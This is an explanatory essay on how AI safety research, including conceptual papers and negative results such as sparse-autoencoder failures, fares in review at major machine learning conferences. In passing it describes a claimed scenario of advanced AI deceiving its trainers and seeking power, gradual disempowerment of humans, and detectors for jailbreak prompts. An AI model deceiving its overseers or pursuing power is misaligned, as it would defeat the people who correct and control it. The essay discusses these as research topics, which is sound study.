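Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, named and explained a slower process than the sudden AI takeover described in most writing on catastrophic risk. Economies, cultures and states have had to serve people to some degree because they depend on human work and thought. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose influence, even if every AI system does what its designers intended.

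"Gradual Disempowerment" is a conceptual paper whose main contribution is to distinguish gradual disempowerment from a sudden takeover. ICML accepted it as a poster in its position track. The paper offers no benchmark gain, and a controlled experiment on the decline of human influence over whole societies is hard to imagine. Its authors concede that nobody has a concrete plan for stopping the process.

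The position track's rules suit such a paper better than the main track's. In its 2026 call, ICML tells reviewers to judge mainly whether the position is compelling and deserves more attention, even if they disagree with it. Authors must discuss at least one credible opposing view and propose steps that someone could take. A position must also be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives".

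A pure definition fits these rules badly. The student's definition of deception can be useless or confusing but not false, so the student would have to turn it into a claim that could be wrong and that someone could act on, such as "developers should stop counting factual errors as deception". This might improve the paper, but it also shifts attention from whether the definition is good to whether developers should follow the advice.

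ICML's position track accepted a few safety papers in 2025. dblp's *42nd ICML 2025* (2025), a bibliography of the proceedings, lists 73 accepted position papers, of which 12 were talks, 12 were spotlight posters and 49 were ordinary posters. Six of the 73, or 8%, have safety terms in their titles: four have "safety", one has "alignment" and one, by Kulveit and colleagues, has "existential risk". Some relevant papers don't have these words in their titles, such as one calling for outside evaluation of AI systems and a system for reporting their flaws, so the real share is probably higher. One of the six, which argues that AI safety should prioritise the future of work, was a talk. An acceptance rate can't be calculated from these figures without the number of safety papers submitted.

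### Routes at NeurIPS

NeurIPS offers the student more options than ICML, but the student has to choose a track and a contribution type before seeing any reviews.

| Route at NeurIPS 2026 | What the student would have to add to the definition |
|---|---|
| Main track, Theory | Exact mathematics and correct proofs; experiments are optional |
| Main track, Concept & Feasibility | Strong support, high originality and the promise of changing the field |
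| Evaluations & Datasets track | A way to measure deception |
| Position track | A recommendation and an argument for it |

Under the NeurIPS Theory guidelines, a rigorous new mathematical framework or definition counts as a significant contribution in its own right, because it can give researchers a vocabulary for new problems. But the student's definition depends on why a chatbot gives an answer, and it isn't obvious how to express that mathematically. A simpler definition that the student can formalise might do better in review but describe deception less well.

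The NeurIPS Concept & Feasibility type, which is for novel ideas too broad to validate in one paper, seems to suit informal ideas. Authors may support their claims with any combination of experiments, analysis and conceptual argument, so by that rule alone a paper with no experiments could qualify. However, the claims must still have strong support, not the partial support that NeurIPS says a workshop paper might offer. The idea must also have the potential to change how researchers approach an important class of problems or understand machine learning, and the guidelines on how to show this potential are written for papers that contain evaluations.

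Both of NeurIPS's examples of this type include experiments. One introduced capsule networks, an unusual design for neural networks, and tested them on variations of the simple task of recognising handwritten digits. The other presented a faster method for approximate statistical inference and tested it on large datasets. Neither resembles a paper whose main contribution is a definition. Capsule networks have not displaced the standard designs in the nine years since, which shows how hard it is to predict what will change a field.

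A very high bar may make acceptance less predictable as well as rarer. The two NeurIPS committees in 2021 hardly agreed on which papers deserved special presentation, and reviewers of a Concept & Feasibility paper must make a similar judgement about exceptional promise. A chair who found the paper by Ngo and colleagues too speculative in 2023 could reach the same decision under the new rules by citing the words "strongly supported".

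### The NeurIPS position track

The first NeurIPS position track, in 2025, was much more selective than the main track. It received nearly 700 submissions and accepted 40 of the 496 that remained after withdrawals and initial rejections (NeurIPS, 2025). That is 8% of the remaining papers, or about 6% of all submissions, compared with 24.5% in the main track.

The organisers had decided to accept few papers so that they could give each one more attention, and they turned down some that had high scores. The low acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that reviewers disliked argument-based papers. Authors complained that accepting so few limited the range of views, and the organisers agreed that future tracks should aim for a higher rate.

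Other features of the pilot could have hurt unfamiliar ideas in particular. In the initial screening, the NeurIPS organisers rejected papers whose argument they had trouble understanding, though they checked every such rejection a second time. Authors couldn't reply directly to reviewers and instead filled in a survey, which area chairs took into account. A student whose reviewer had confused deception with error would have had less chance to correct the misunderstanding than in the main track.

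Around 35% of reviewers were unresponsive, and finding replacements delayed decisions so much that some authors missed other conferences' deadlines (NeurIPS, 2026). For 2026 the organisers restored the discussion between authors and reviewers and adopted the main track's timetable and reviewer pool. They also gave more weight to how well authors argue for their position and less to whether it is likely to start a discussion.

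Under its new criteria, NeurIPS doesn't accept the urgency or importance of a position as an excuse for weak argument, and it requires claims about machine learning systems to have a basis in technical research. This seems especially relevant to safety papers, because someone who believes that AI could end human civilisation may feel that a warning shouldn't have to wait for complete evidence. The size of the danger can make a paper significant, but the paper still needs a complete argument.

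In 2026 the track also had to deal with machine-written papers. NeurIPS (2026) required people to write the final text themselves, apart from copy-editing and similar small changes. The organisers rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, for breaking this rule, and asked for proof that another 123 had followed it. They rejected 77 of the 178 because of their AI-text detector scores alone. Another 79 had somewhat lower scores, but the authors' other submissions also showed suspicious signs. In the remaining 22 cases, the authors had denied using AI or failed to declare it.

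When the organisers tested the detector before relying on it, it flagged none of the ten passages that a language model had only proofread or lightly edited, though ten is a small sample. Decisions on the remaining papers were due on 24 September 2026. NeurIPS has not announced on its blog how many position papers it accepted, or how papers of each contribution type fared, so it is too early to say whether the new rules have made either route easier for safety researchers.

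### The case for strict reviewing

Arguments are hard to check, especially those with several steps. One example is the claim that AGI trained like today's models would deceive its trainers, keep goals of its own and seek power to achieve them. A reviewer who gives each of these three steps a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim a 73% chance, while a reviewer who gives each step 70% should give it 34%. Both may have read the paper carefully, and it may contain nothing that could settle their disagreement. Ngo and colleagues claim only that AGI *could* do these things, which is easier to defend but harder to disprove.

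Vague claims also take little work to produce. A group that reports a benchmark gain must train a chatbot and run it on 400 requests, even if the gain turns out to be luck. An author can write nine pages about the nature of deception in a weekend, and a language model can do it in minutes. The detector flagged every passage of text in 28.2% of the 2026 position submissions, compared with 2.1% of a sample from the Evaluations & Datasets track. The NeurIPS organisers object that fluent machine-written text shifts the work of checking from the author to the reviewer. Experimental researchers can also use language models, but they still need results to write about.

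One argument for conceptual papers is that a bad definition can spoil every experiment that depends on it. Suppose a group measures deception by counting false statements. In 1,000 answers, its chatbot makes 100 honest mistakes, tells 20 deliberate falsehoods and gives 30 answers that are true but chosen to mislead. The group would report a deception rate of 12%, although the real rate is 5%. If the group then trains the chatbot to make no honest mistakes, the measured rate falls ten points to 2%, but the chatbot still deceives users in 5% of its answers.

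If a measure of deception doesn't distinguish mistakes from deliberate falsehoods, more seeds and better baselines won't reveal the problem. Ten other groups could use the same measure, and all ten may report progress that has nothing to do with deception. A conceptual paper that pointed out the distinction could be more useful than any of their papers, even without an experiment, because it could save so much wasted effort. Typical conceptual papers may not be this useful, and some would replace a crude definition that researchers can apply with a subtle one that they can't.

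Reviewers could be strict about this without asking for a benchmark gain. They could ask the student to have two people independently apply the definition to 50 real chatbot answers, including the awkward ones. If they often disagree, the definition is too vague to build a test on. If they agree but classify an obvious lie as honest, the definition is wrong for the purpose. The exercise would take a few days and very little computing power. It wouldn't work for AGI or gradual disempowerment, because the cases don't exist yet, but reviewers can at least require authors to explain what they would expect to observe in the next few years if they were wrong.

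## How negative results in safety research fare in review

Unlike most conceptual papers, a paper reporting a negative result often has a table of scores, but the scores show that something failed. Suppose the chatbot group's new training method had produced 320 refusals out of 400, as many as the best earlier method. The group would have to decide whether the result was worth writing a nine-page paper about, and reviewers would have to decide whether it was useful to other researchers.

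### Four kinds of negative result

A tie with the baseline suggests that the method does not work. Other researchers can learn from this result if the test could have detected a worthwhile improvement, the group implemented the method correctly, and there was some reason to expect it to work. If the group made a programming error, the result is not evidence about the method.

To refute a published result, a critic has to test what the original paper claimed, preferably by first reproducing its numbers and then showing what makes them disappear. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a paper that won an award at ICML in 2022 and claimed that training a model on a condensed version of a dataset protects the privacy of the original data. Carlini and colleagues replied that the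 method was no more private than a naive baseline and that its proof relied on an assumption stronger than its conclusion.

An impossibility proof shows that nobody can reach a goal under certain assumptions. The proof has to be correct, and its assumptions have to cover cases people care about. Suppose a court uses a score to predict who will reoffend. In each of two groups, 60% of the people who score "high" reoffend, as do 10% of those who score "low". Half of the first group reoffend, so 80 out of 100 must score "high". A fifth of the second group reoffend, so 20 out of 100 must score "high". Among people who do not reoffend, the score then labels 64% of the first group "high" (32 of 50) but only 10% of the second (8 of 80).

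Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2017 that this is a general problem. Unless the score predicts perfectly or both groups reoffend at the same rate, it can't indicate the same risk of reoffending in both groups and also have the same average in each group, both for people who reoffend and for people who don't. A developer who knows this can stop looking for a score that is fair in every sense and decide which sense matters most.

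The fourth kind is an inconclusive null, an experiment that finds no difference but is too weak to rule out a useful difference. If the chatbot group had used only 50 requests and both chatbots had refused 40, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in refusal rates would run from about −16 to +16 points, so the new method could be much better or much worse. With 400 requests and 320 refusals for each chatbot, the interval runs from about −5.5 to +5.5 points, which at least rules out a seven-point gain.

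A null result from a low-powered experiment is weak evidence against a method, because the experiment would probably have found no effect even if the method worked. Suppose a researcher gives a method a 50% chance of working, then runs a test with a 5% false-positive rate and finds no effect. If the test had an 80% chance of detecting a method that works (80% power), the researcher should lower that 50% to 17% (0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95)). If the test had 20% power, the 50% should fall only to 46%.

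In *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) define a negative result as a failure to reject the hypothesis that a method predicts no better than existing ones. A drawback of this definition is that it covers both well-tested failures and inconclusive null results. They do distinguish new methods that fail to beat the state of the art from established methods that do worse than expected, and think failures of established methods are published more often.

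### What a filter does to the published record

Suppose 20 groups independently test a useless method, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one finds an effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If conferences accept only positive findings, readers may see one successful test and never hear of the 19 failures. This is similar to one group reporting only the best of many runs, except that every group may have reported its work honestly.

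A filter also matters when each group tests a different method. Suppose researchers test 1,000 methods, of which 10% work, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate:

| | Positive finding | Null | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method works | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Method does not work | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 positive findings, 80 (64%) are correct, compared with 855 (98%) of the 875 null results. A conference that accepted only the positive findings would therefore choose the less reliable results.

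Publishing the null results would save other groups from trying the same methods and help readers when someone repeats a test, though it would not change the share of positive findings that are true. Suppose another group repeats all 125 successful tests with the same power and error rate. About 64 of the 80 working methods succeed again, but only about two of the 45 useless ones do, so a method that has succeeded twice has a 97% chance of working. If conferences reject the failed repeats, readers can't tell which of the original findings are now in doubt.

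Rejecting negative results can also affect which ideas researchers try. Suppose a student has an ambitious idea with a 30% chance of working and a safe one with a 90% chance, and reviewers accept a quarter of papers about methods that work. If they accept no papers about failures, the ambitious idea has a 7.5% chance of leading to an acceptance and the safe one has a 22.5% chance. If they also accept a quarter of papers about failures, both ideas have a 25% chance. Karl and colleagues make the same argument without numbers, saying that researchers who must publish regularly choose projects that are unlikely to fail. They admit this is a conjecture, since nobody can count the ideas that researchers never pursued.

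There is also a case for some filtering. Publishing every null result in the example would mean seven papers about failures for every paper about a success, at conferences that already struggle to find reviewers. Many of the failures would interest only the few people considering the same method, who could find them in a preprint or a database. Karl and colleagues don't want most publications to be about negative results either, but they object to reviewers treating predictive performance as a stand-in for a paper's worth. As an example of the danger, they cite a review that identified 2,212 studies of machine learning for diagnosing or forecasting COVID-19, examined the 62 most promising, and found that none of the models was of any clinical use.

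### A popular tool loses to simple baselines

The best recent test of how negative results fare in safety research concerns sparse autoencoders, a tool for reading what goes on inside a language model. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activations. A single number often responds to several unrelated concepts, so looking at the numbers one by one is not very informative. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

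x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a pattern in the dictionary, and each z measures how strongly its pattern is present. Training rewards the network for reproducing x accurately while keeping nearly all the z's at zero. Researchers hope that each pattern, or feature, will match one concept that a person can understand. If a feature stood for deception, developers could watch for it or turn it down.

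In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted the results of a practical test of detectors for prompts that ask for harmful help. These included prompts with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's safety training. The baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the raw activations with weights learned from labelled examples. The team trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks they had not seen in training.

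The linear probe was nearly perfect on the new prompts, with an AUROC above 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random harmful prompt than to a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. A detector that used a single feature from the autoencoder couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features fitted the training data well but did worse than the probe on the new prompts. The team had expected it to do better, because a detector limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

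Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team could not determine why the autoencoders failed. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoders may have missed the right features or learned them badly. Better training might fix a bad autoencoder, but it couldn't make a complicated concept simple.

The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the most successful features seemed to detect question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. Correcting such flaws probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was a little unfair to the autoencoder.

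Smith and colleagues deprioritized fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, partly because other teams had found similar problems. They suspected that the field had invested too much in the tool, but they did not call it useless or rule out returning to it. They published the findings as informal notes, which they did not consider "a good fit for turning into a paper". The notes covered several loosely connected experiments, which could explain that judgement without any fear of reviewers. Two members of the team, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also co-wrote a negative paper that went to ICML.

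*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 113 datasets, with tasks that included recognising front-page headlines and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers thought that sparse autoencoders might be most useful under difficult conditions, so they tried four: very few training examples, far more examples of one class than the other, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

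In most of the comparisons, the researchers tested whether adding autoencoder-based detectors would help a practitioner who already has five standard methods, such as logistic regression. For each dataset, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data and measures it on separate test data. Under ordinary conditions, the practitioner picked an autoencoder for 14 of the 113 datasets, but average performance fell slightly. Adding autoencoders brought no average improvement when data were scarce or classes were unequal. With wrong labels or shifted test data, the researchers compared an autoencoder directly with logistic regression, and the autoencoder did no better on average. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes these results as "substantially more negative" than those the researchers had posted a few months earlier.

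*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether methods could detect a concept in a text and steer a model into including it in an answer. It used 500 concepts for each of four locations inside two language models. For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

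| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from the same paper | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Difference in means is a very simple method that takes the difference between the average activations for texts with and without a concept. It easily beat the ordinary autoencoder at detection, but most of that gap disappeared when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the autoencoder's feature. The autoencoder's poor detection score was therefore largely due to the feature labels, which a language model had written automatically. Choosing the feature with labelled examples did not improve steering.

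### Later findings

Some of the later evidence is worse for sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to test whether autoencoders could find them. In their more realistic setting, where some features were much rarer than others, four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce its input well without finding most of the features that make it up.

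They also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding part of each autoencoder at or near random values. These partly random versions scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on a test of how interpretable the features were, 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted changes to a model. These scores are therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. The result doesn't show that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing, because the rest of each partly random network could still learn. But researchers who competed to raise these scores may have made less progress than they thought.

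Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defended autoencoders in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched features to the tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, and kept the features that matched best and seemed likely to affect the model's output. With these features, autoencoders came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a way of retraining a model that takes relatively little compute, but still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen find the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because developers had trained the model to follow instructions. Because they selected the best features, their result is better evidence of what some features can do than of what a user should expect from a typical one.

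The *AxBench* scores show that the sparse autoencoders it tested steer badly with the labels it used, but not that sparse autoencoders in general are bad at steering. Publishing the negative result was still useful because it gave defenders of sparse autoencoders a specific claim and a public test to work with.

The results also influenced research without first appearing in conference proceedings. In the personal blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga identifies the DeepMind team's announcement as the apparent turning point in opinion. By December 2025 the team had moved further from its original aims. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) writes that the team now preferred work it could test on current models over attempts to understand a model completely.

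### What two acceptances can show

ICML accepted both *AxBench* and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* for its 2025 conference. These two acceptances are weak evidence about how often reviewers reject negative results about safety tools. If researchers had submitted 40 such papers, there would have been at least two acceptances whether reviewers accepted a quarter of them or a tenth.

*AxBench* is also a mixed case, because it combined a negative result about autoencoders with a new benchmark and a new method that steered better than autoencoders. A reviewer who disliked negative results could have accepted it for either contribution. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* is closer to a pure negative result, but it tested a tool that many laboratories were using, and did so on 113 datasets. A student who found that a little-known method failed on three datasets could not count on the same reception.

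In both papers, the negative result was easy to see from a comparison of scores. A reviewer who looks for numbers can understand a table showing a fashionable method's losses as quickly as one showing a new method's gains. A preference for benchmark scores may therefore help critics who show that a simple baseline does better, but hurt those who argue that the benchmark measures the wrong thing.

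### Surprise as a condition of acceptance

NeurIPS introduced its Negative Results contribution type a year after these acceptances. Its guidelines require authors to do more than report a failed experiment. They must support the finding with careful experiments guided by conjectures about the cause, rigorous proofs, or both. The result must contradict something many people believe and change how researchers approach an important question, but authors don't have to offer a remedy.

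NeurIPS's example of what would fail is a proof that a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a straight boundary, can't reproduce a curved one. The proof could be rigorous, clear and important, but it would surprise nobody. NeurIPS also gives two papers as good examples. One is the impossibility proof by Kleinberg and colleagues. In the other, Zhang and colleagues asked why large neural networks do well on examples they have not seen. At the time, many researchers credited limits on what the networks could represent, or techniques that discourage them from memorising. Zhang and colleagues argued from experiments and theory that neither could be the explanation, and only speculated about what the right one was.

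The negative results type suits impossibility proofs well, though an author might still prefer to submit one as Theory, because NeurIPS doesn't announce an especially high bar for that type. A refutation fits if many people believed the claim. A correct refutation of an obscure paper may still fail the tests of surprise and importance.

Most methods that do not work are left out. The chatbot group's tie would probably not qualify, because nobody outside the group had expected its new method to succeed. All inconclusive null results are left out, which is reasonable, since a result with no clear interpretation can't change how researchers approach a question.

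Requiring negative results to be surprising favors results that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose researchers are 90% sure that a method works, and a test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate finds no effect. The method still has a 65% chance of working. If they had been only 10% sure, the same result would leave a 2% chance. NeurIPS therefore has a good reason to demand deeper analysis of a surprising failure. But the rule also keeps out many of the failures that are most likely to be real, including those whose publication could save another group four months of work.

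It is hard to say whether the DeepMind team's findings would have qualified. They contradicted a common hope about a popular tool, and the team tried several ways of training it. But the team had several possible explanations for the failure and had not run an experiment that could distinguish between them, so a strict reviewer could have asked for more analysis. If NeurIPS publishes acceptance figures by contribution type, they may miss some negative results, because authors can still submit those as General.

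### Tracks for refutations and reproductions

Schaeffer and colleagues think the big conferences need a separate track for critiques. These conferences have no editorial board that can retract a flawed paper or attach a correction after acceptance, so a refutation often ends up on a blog or social media. In one of their examples, a researcher found that a new training algorithm had looked better than the standard one only because its developers had tuned the standard one badly. The researcher never wrote a paper about it because they believed the field would not value one.

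The proposed "Refutations and Critiques" track would use ordinary peer review, in which researchers whose paper was criticised would take part. Researchers could also use the track to correct their own work. It would cover more than failures to reproduce a number. For example, several papers warned that language models would quickly degrade if developers trained them on text written by earlier models. Later papers objected that these experiments had trained each new model only on the latest model's output. Models trained on a mixture of real and machine-written text degraded little or not at all. The first results might therefore be reproducible but still a poor guide to what developers will do.

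Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their evidence is personal experience and anecdote. Conferences already accept some critiques without a separate track, including the work that broke the defences against adversarial examples. A separate track could make matters worse if main-track reviewers started telling critics to submit there, or if employers gave its papers less weight. But reviewers in such a track would expect a critique and be less likely to ask for a new method.

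The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began at ICLR in 2018 as an invitation to repeat published experiments, and became an official NeurIPS track in 2026. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), the field's emphasis on novelty does not easily reward such studies, because they don't introduce new designs or beat the state of the art. The organisers consider a careful failure to reproduce a result no less valuable than a confirmation.

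Authors must first get their paper accepted by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which takes submissions all year. The organisers then mainly check whether the paper fits the track. A group can therefore spend as long as it needs on a reproduction without aiming for a May deadline, although the journal had to accept the paper by 30 September for it to qualify for this year's meeting.

NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* limits the track to papers on claims published since 2025 in leading machine learning conferences and journals. A group could re-examine *AxBench*, but could not submit a reproduction of the 2023 work that made sparse autoencoders popular. Accepted papers get a presentation in Sydney but do not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings, so they would not give a student the NeurIPS publication they might need.

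NeurIPS (2026) accepted 16 papers for the track, compared with 5,290 in the previous year's main track. Some of the 16 may confirm earlier results, and the track covers all of machine learning, so it can include only a few failed reproductions of safety research. Most safety researchers with a negative result are still more likely to get into NeurIPS through the main track.

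## How far safety researchers depend on these conferences

Reviewers' preferences can influence only researchers who need or want an acceptance, and those researchers differ a lot in what else they can do with their work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders as informal notes, and many people in the field read them anyway. A doctoral student with the same results would have had more reason to turn them into a conference paper.

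### Safety papers at the three conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, used a language model to categorize the 55,794 papers accepted by ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and by NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. Based on titles and abstracts, the model classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety papers.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
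|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The definition is fairly narrow, covering misalignment and the risks of the most advanced systems, with separate categories for fairness and for truthfulness and reliability. A paper on reducing racial bias in lending software would count as fairness, although it aims to prevent harm. Because the model classified papers using only their titles and abstracts, some of the growth may come from authors who describe familiar work as safety research now that the subject is popular. But this relabelling is unlikely to explain a hundredfold increase.

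Four subjects make up 73% of the safety papers: interpretability (657), training models to behave as intended (457), resistance to adversarial inputs (298) and red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses (286). Only 27 papers are about agent foundations, the theory of what an agent is and how it should make decisions. Another 26 are about policy and governance, and eight about strategy and forecasting.

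Critics would expect this pattern, because the four big subjects are easy to measure and the three small ones mostly aren't. However, the count includes only accepted papers, and conceptual researchers may submit little to these conferences, either because they expect rejection or because their readers are elsewhere. Each paper also has just one label, which can make a subject look smaller than it is. Only nine papers are labelled as control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm, but some of the 53 labelled as monitoring may also be about control.

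The researchers also searched the papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found such a link in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. They estimate that they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the share to about 17%. Most of the growth has therefore come from outside the organisations that specialise in safety, probably in large part from ordinary university groups.

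### Who needs an acceptance

Some universities decide which publications count by checking whether a standard database lists the journal. *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) describes requests from authors to get *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) into two such databases, Scopus and Web of Science. The editors recalled that this mattered at universities in South America and Europe. Scopus approved the journal in January 2025. A university with such a rule gives no credit for a forum post, however good, and a student there has to publish in a venue that the database lists.

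*Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025) draws on Neel Nanda's experience of supervising more than 20 papers. Nanda, who works on DeepMind's interpretability team, prefers to do whatever work has the most scientific value and adapt it for reviewers at the end, if at all. But he adds that he is in a fortunate position and that "there are real career incentives around getting published". He also thinks careful replications and negative results are valuable, but that many reviewers and researchers, judging by their behaviour, disagree.

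Nanda, a senior safety researcher, advises beginners to choose projects with an obvious story, such as a method that beats the state of the art on some metric. This is the choice that critics worry about. He recommends it because beginners struggle to tell when they have learned enough to write a paper, not because reviewers like high scores. He also wants authors to put real effort into making their baselines strong. A student who follows all of his advice would learn to make fair comparisons, which is a useful skill, but might also get used to picking questions that a comparison can settle.

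Independent researchers and fellows on short training programmes may need acceptances even more than students do, because they can't rely on the reputation of a university or company. Many do get papers accepted. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, has the most papers of any organisation in the LessWrong count, with 48. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, has 46, and Google DeepMind has 42. The order means little, because the people who compiled the count credited a fellowship with a paper even when only the acknowledgements mentioned it, and they were more lenient with Mila than with the companies.

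It is harder to tell what funders want. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, compared with ten for the next philanthropic funder. Its grants often lead to conference papers, but the acknowledgements don't show whether applicants needed earlier acceptances to get the money. The organisers of a new journal for alignment research hope to make the field's best work recognisable to funders and other outsiders. They presumably think funders struggle to recognise it now, and an applicant who suspects the same has a reason to publish at a well-known conference.

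Staff at safety organisations probably have more freedom. Their managers understand the subject and can judge a report by reading it. But the organisation may depend on donors who can't, and a researcher on a two-year contract has to think about the next employer.

Employees of AI companies have a salary, colleagues who can criticise their work, and a company website that people read, but they still often publish at the conferences. Google presented more than 130 papers on all subjects at ICML 2026, which it also sponsored (Google, 2026). Among the safety papers, Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. DeepMind led only 42 of its 107 papers, and its researchers helped with the other 65. In many of those 65, the lead author may be a student or fellow who needs the acceptance much more than the DeepMind mentor does.

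Employers could stop requiring conference acceptances and still push researchers toward short projects. If an employer counts finished preprints instead, the student choosing between three short projects a year and one long one still gets 3.6 times as many preprints from the short projects. The long project becomes more attractive only if the employer reads the work and can tell that it is better.

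### Ten well-known safety works

The ten works below are a small sample that can illustrate how influential safety research reaches its readers. Eight appeared in earlier examples, and two are new. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists technical problems for the field, such as detecting hazards and making systems withstand them. *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues), which won an outstanding-paper award from ICLR in 2025, discusses why simple attacks, or even harmless retraining, can undo a language model's safety training.

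| Work | First online | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | 2017 | NeurIPS 2017 |
| *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* | 2018 | ICML 2018 |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | 2019 | None of the three |
| *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* | 2019 | NeurIPS 2021 |
| *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* | 2021 | None of the three |
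| *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* | 2022 | ICLR 2024 |
| *HarmBench* | 2024 | ICML 2024 |
| *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* | 2024 | ICLR 2025 |
| *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* | 2025 | ICML 2025, position track |
| DeepMind's notes on sparse autoencoders | 2025 | None of the three |

All ten works were online before any of the three conferences made a decision about them, in two cases more than a year before. Seven later passed peer review at one of the conferences. The other three are a conceptual paper, a list of open problems and a set of negative results, kinds of work that critics expect to fare badly. But the DeepMind team chose not to write up its negative results as a paper, and there is no sign that the other two were rejected. The seven accepted works also include conceptual papers and a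 negative result.

Ten hand-picked works can't prove anything about the field. The sample probably favours the conferences, since two of the papers are well known partly because they won conference awards. Someone at an AI company might have picked more technical reports that never went to a conference.

### Preprints, forums and workshops

| Outlet | Time to a decision | Who checks the work | Formal publication |
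|---|---|---|---|
| Main track of the three conferences | 82 to 141 days | Three or more reviewers and an area chair | Yes |
| TMLR | 97 days (median for shorter papers, 2024) | Reviewers and an editor | Yes |
| Conference workshop | About four weeks | Depends on the workshop | Usually not |
| Preprint | No decision needed | Nobody, beyond basic screening | No |
| Online forum | No decision needed | Readers who choose to comment | No |
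| Company research page | Up to the company | Colleagues | No |

Preprints and forum posts are the quickest way to reach other safety researchers. Much of the discussion happens on LessWrong and on the Alignment Forum, a related site for more technical work. According to *An Alignment Journal*, which sets out plans for the new journal, a few papers get deep scrutiny online, but most get no expert review unless they are very popular. Universities also give experts little credit for commenting on a forum. The journal's organisers have an interest in pointing out the faults of other outlets, but this complaint seems fair.

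Online criticism can continue for years after a conference's fixed review period ends. Turner added his objection to the power-seeking theory to a forum post in 2023, well after NeurIPS had accepted the paper, and no conference would have given him a place to attach it.

Workshops are small meetings on a single subject, usually held just after a conference. ICLR's *Call for Workshops* describes them as an informal venue for work in progress. For the 2027 workshops, it suggests a paper deadline of 1 February and requires decisions by 26 February. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals. The accepted workshops include one on the safety and security of AI agents, one on putting interpretability on firmer scientific foundations and one on failures of AI in biology.

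A workshop suits the student with a new definition of deception, who currently needs criticism more than a credential. The suggested deadline for NeurIPS workshop papers was 29 August, nearly four months after the main track's. But workshops often aren't very selective, attending is expensive, and a workshop paper does little for a career. Most workshops don't publish formal proceedings, so the student can usually submit a longer version elsewhere.

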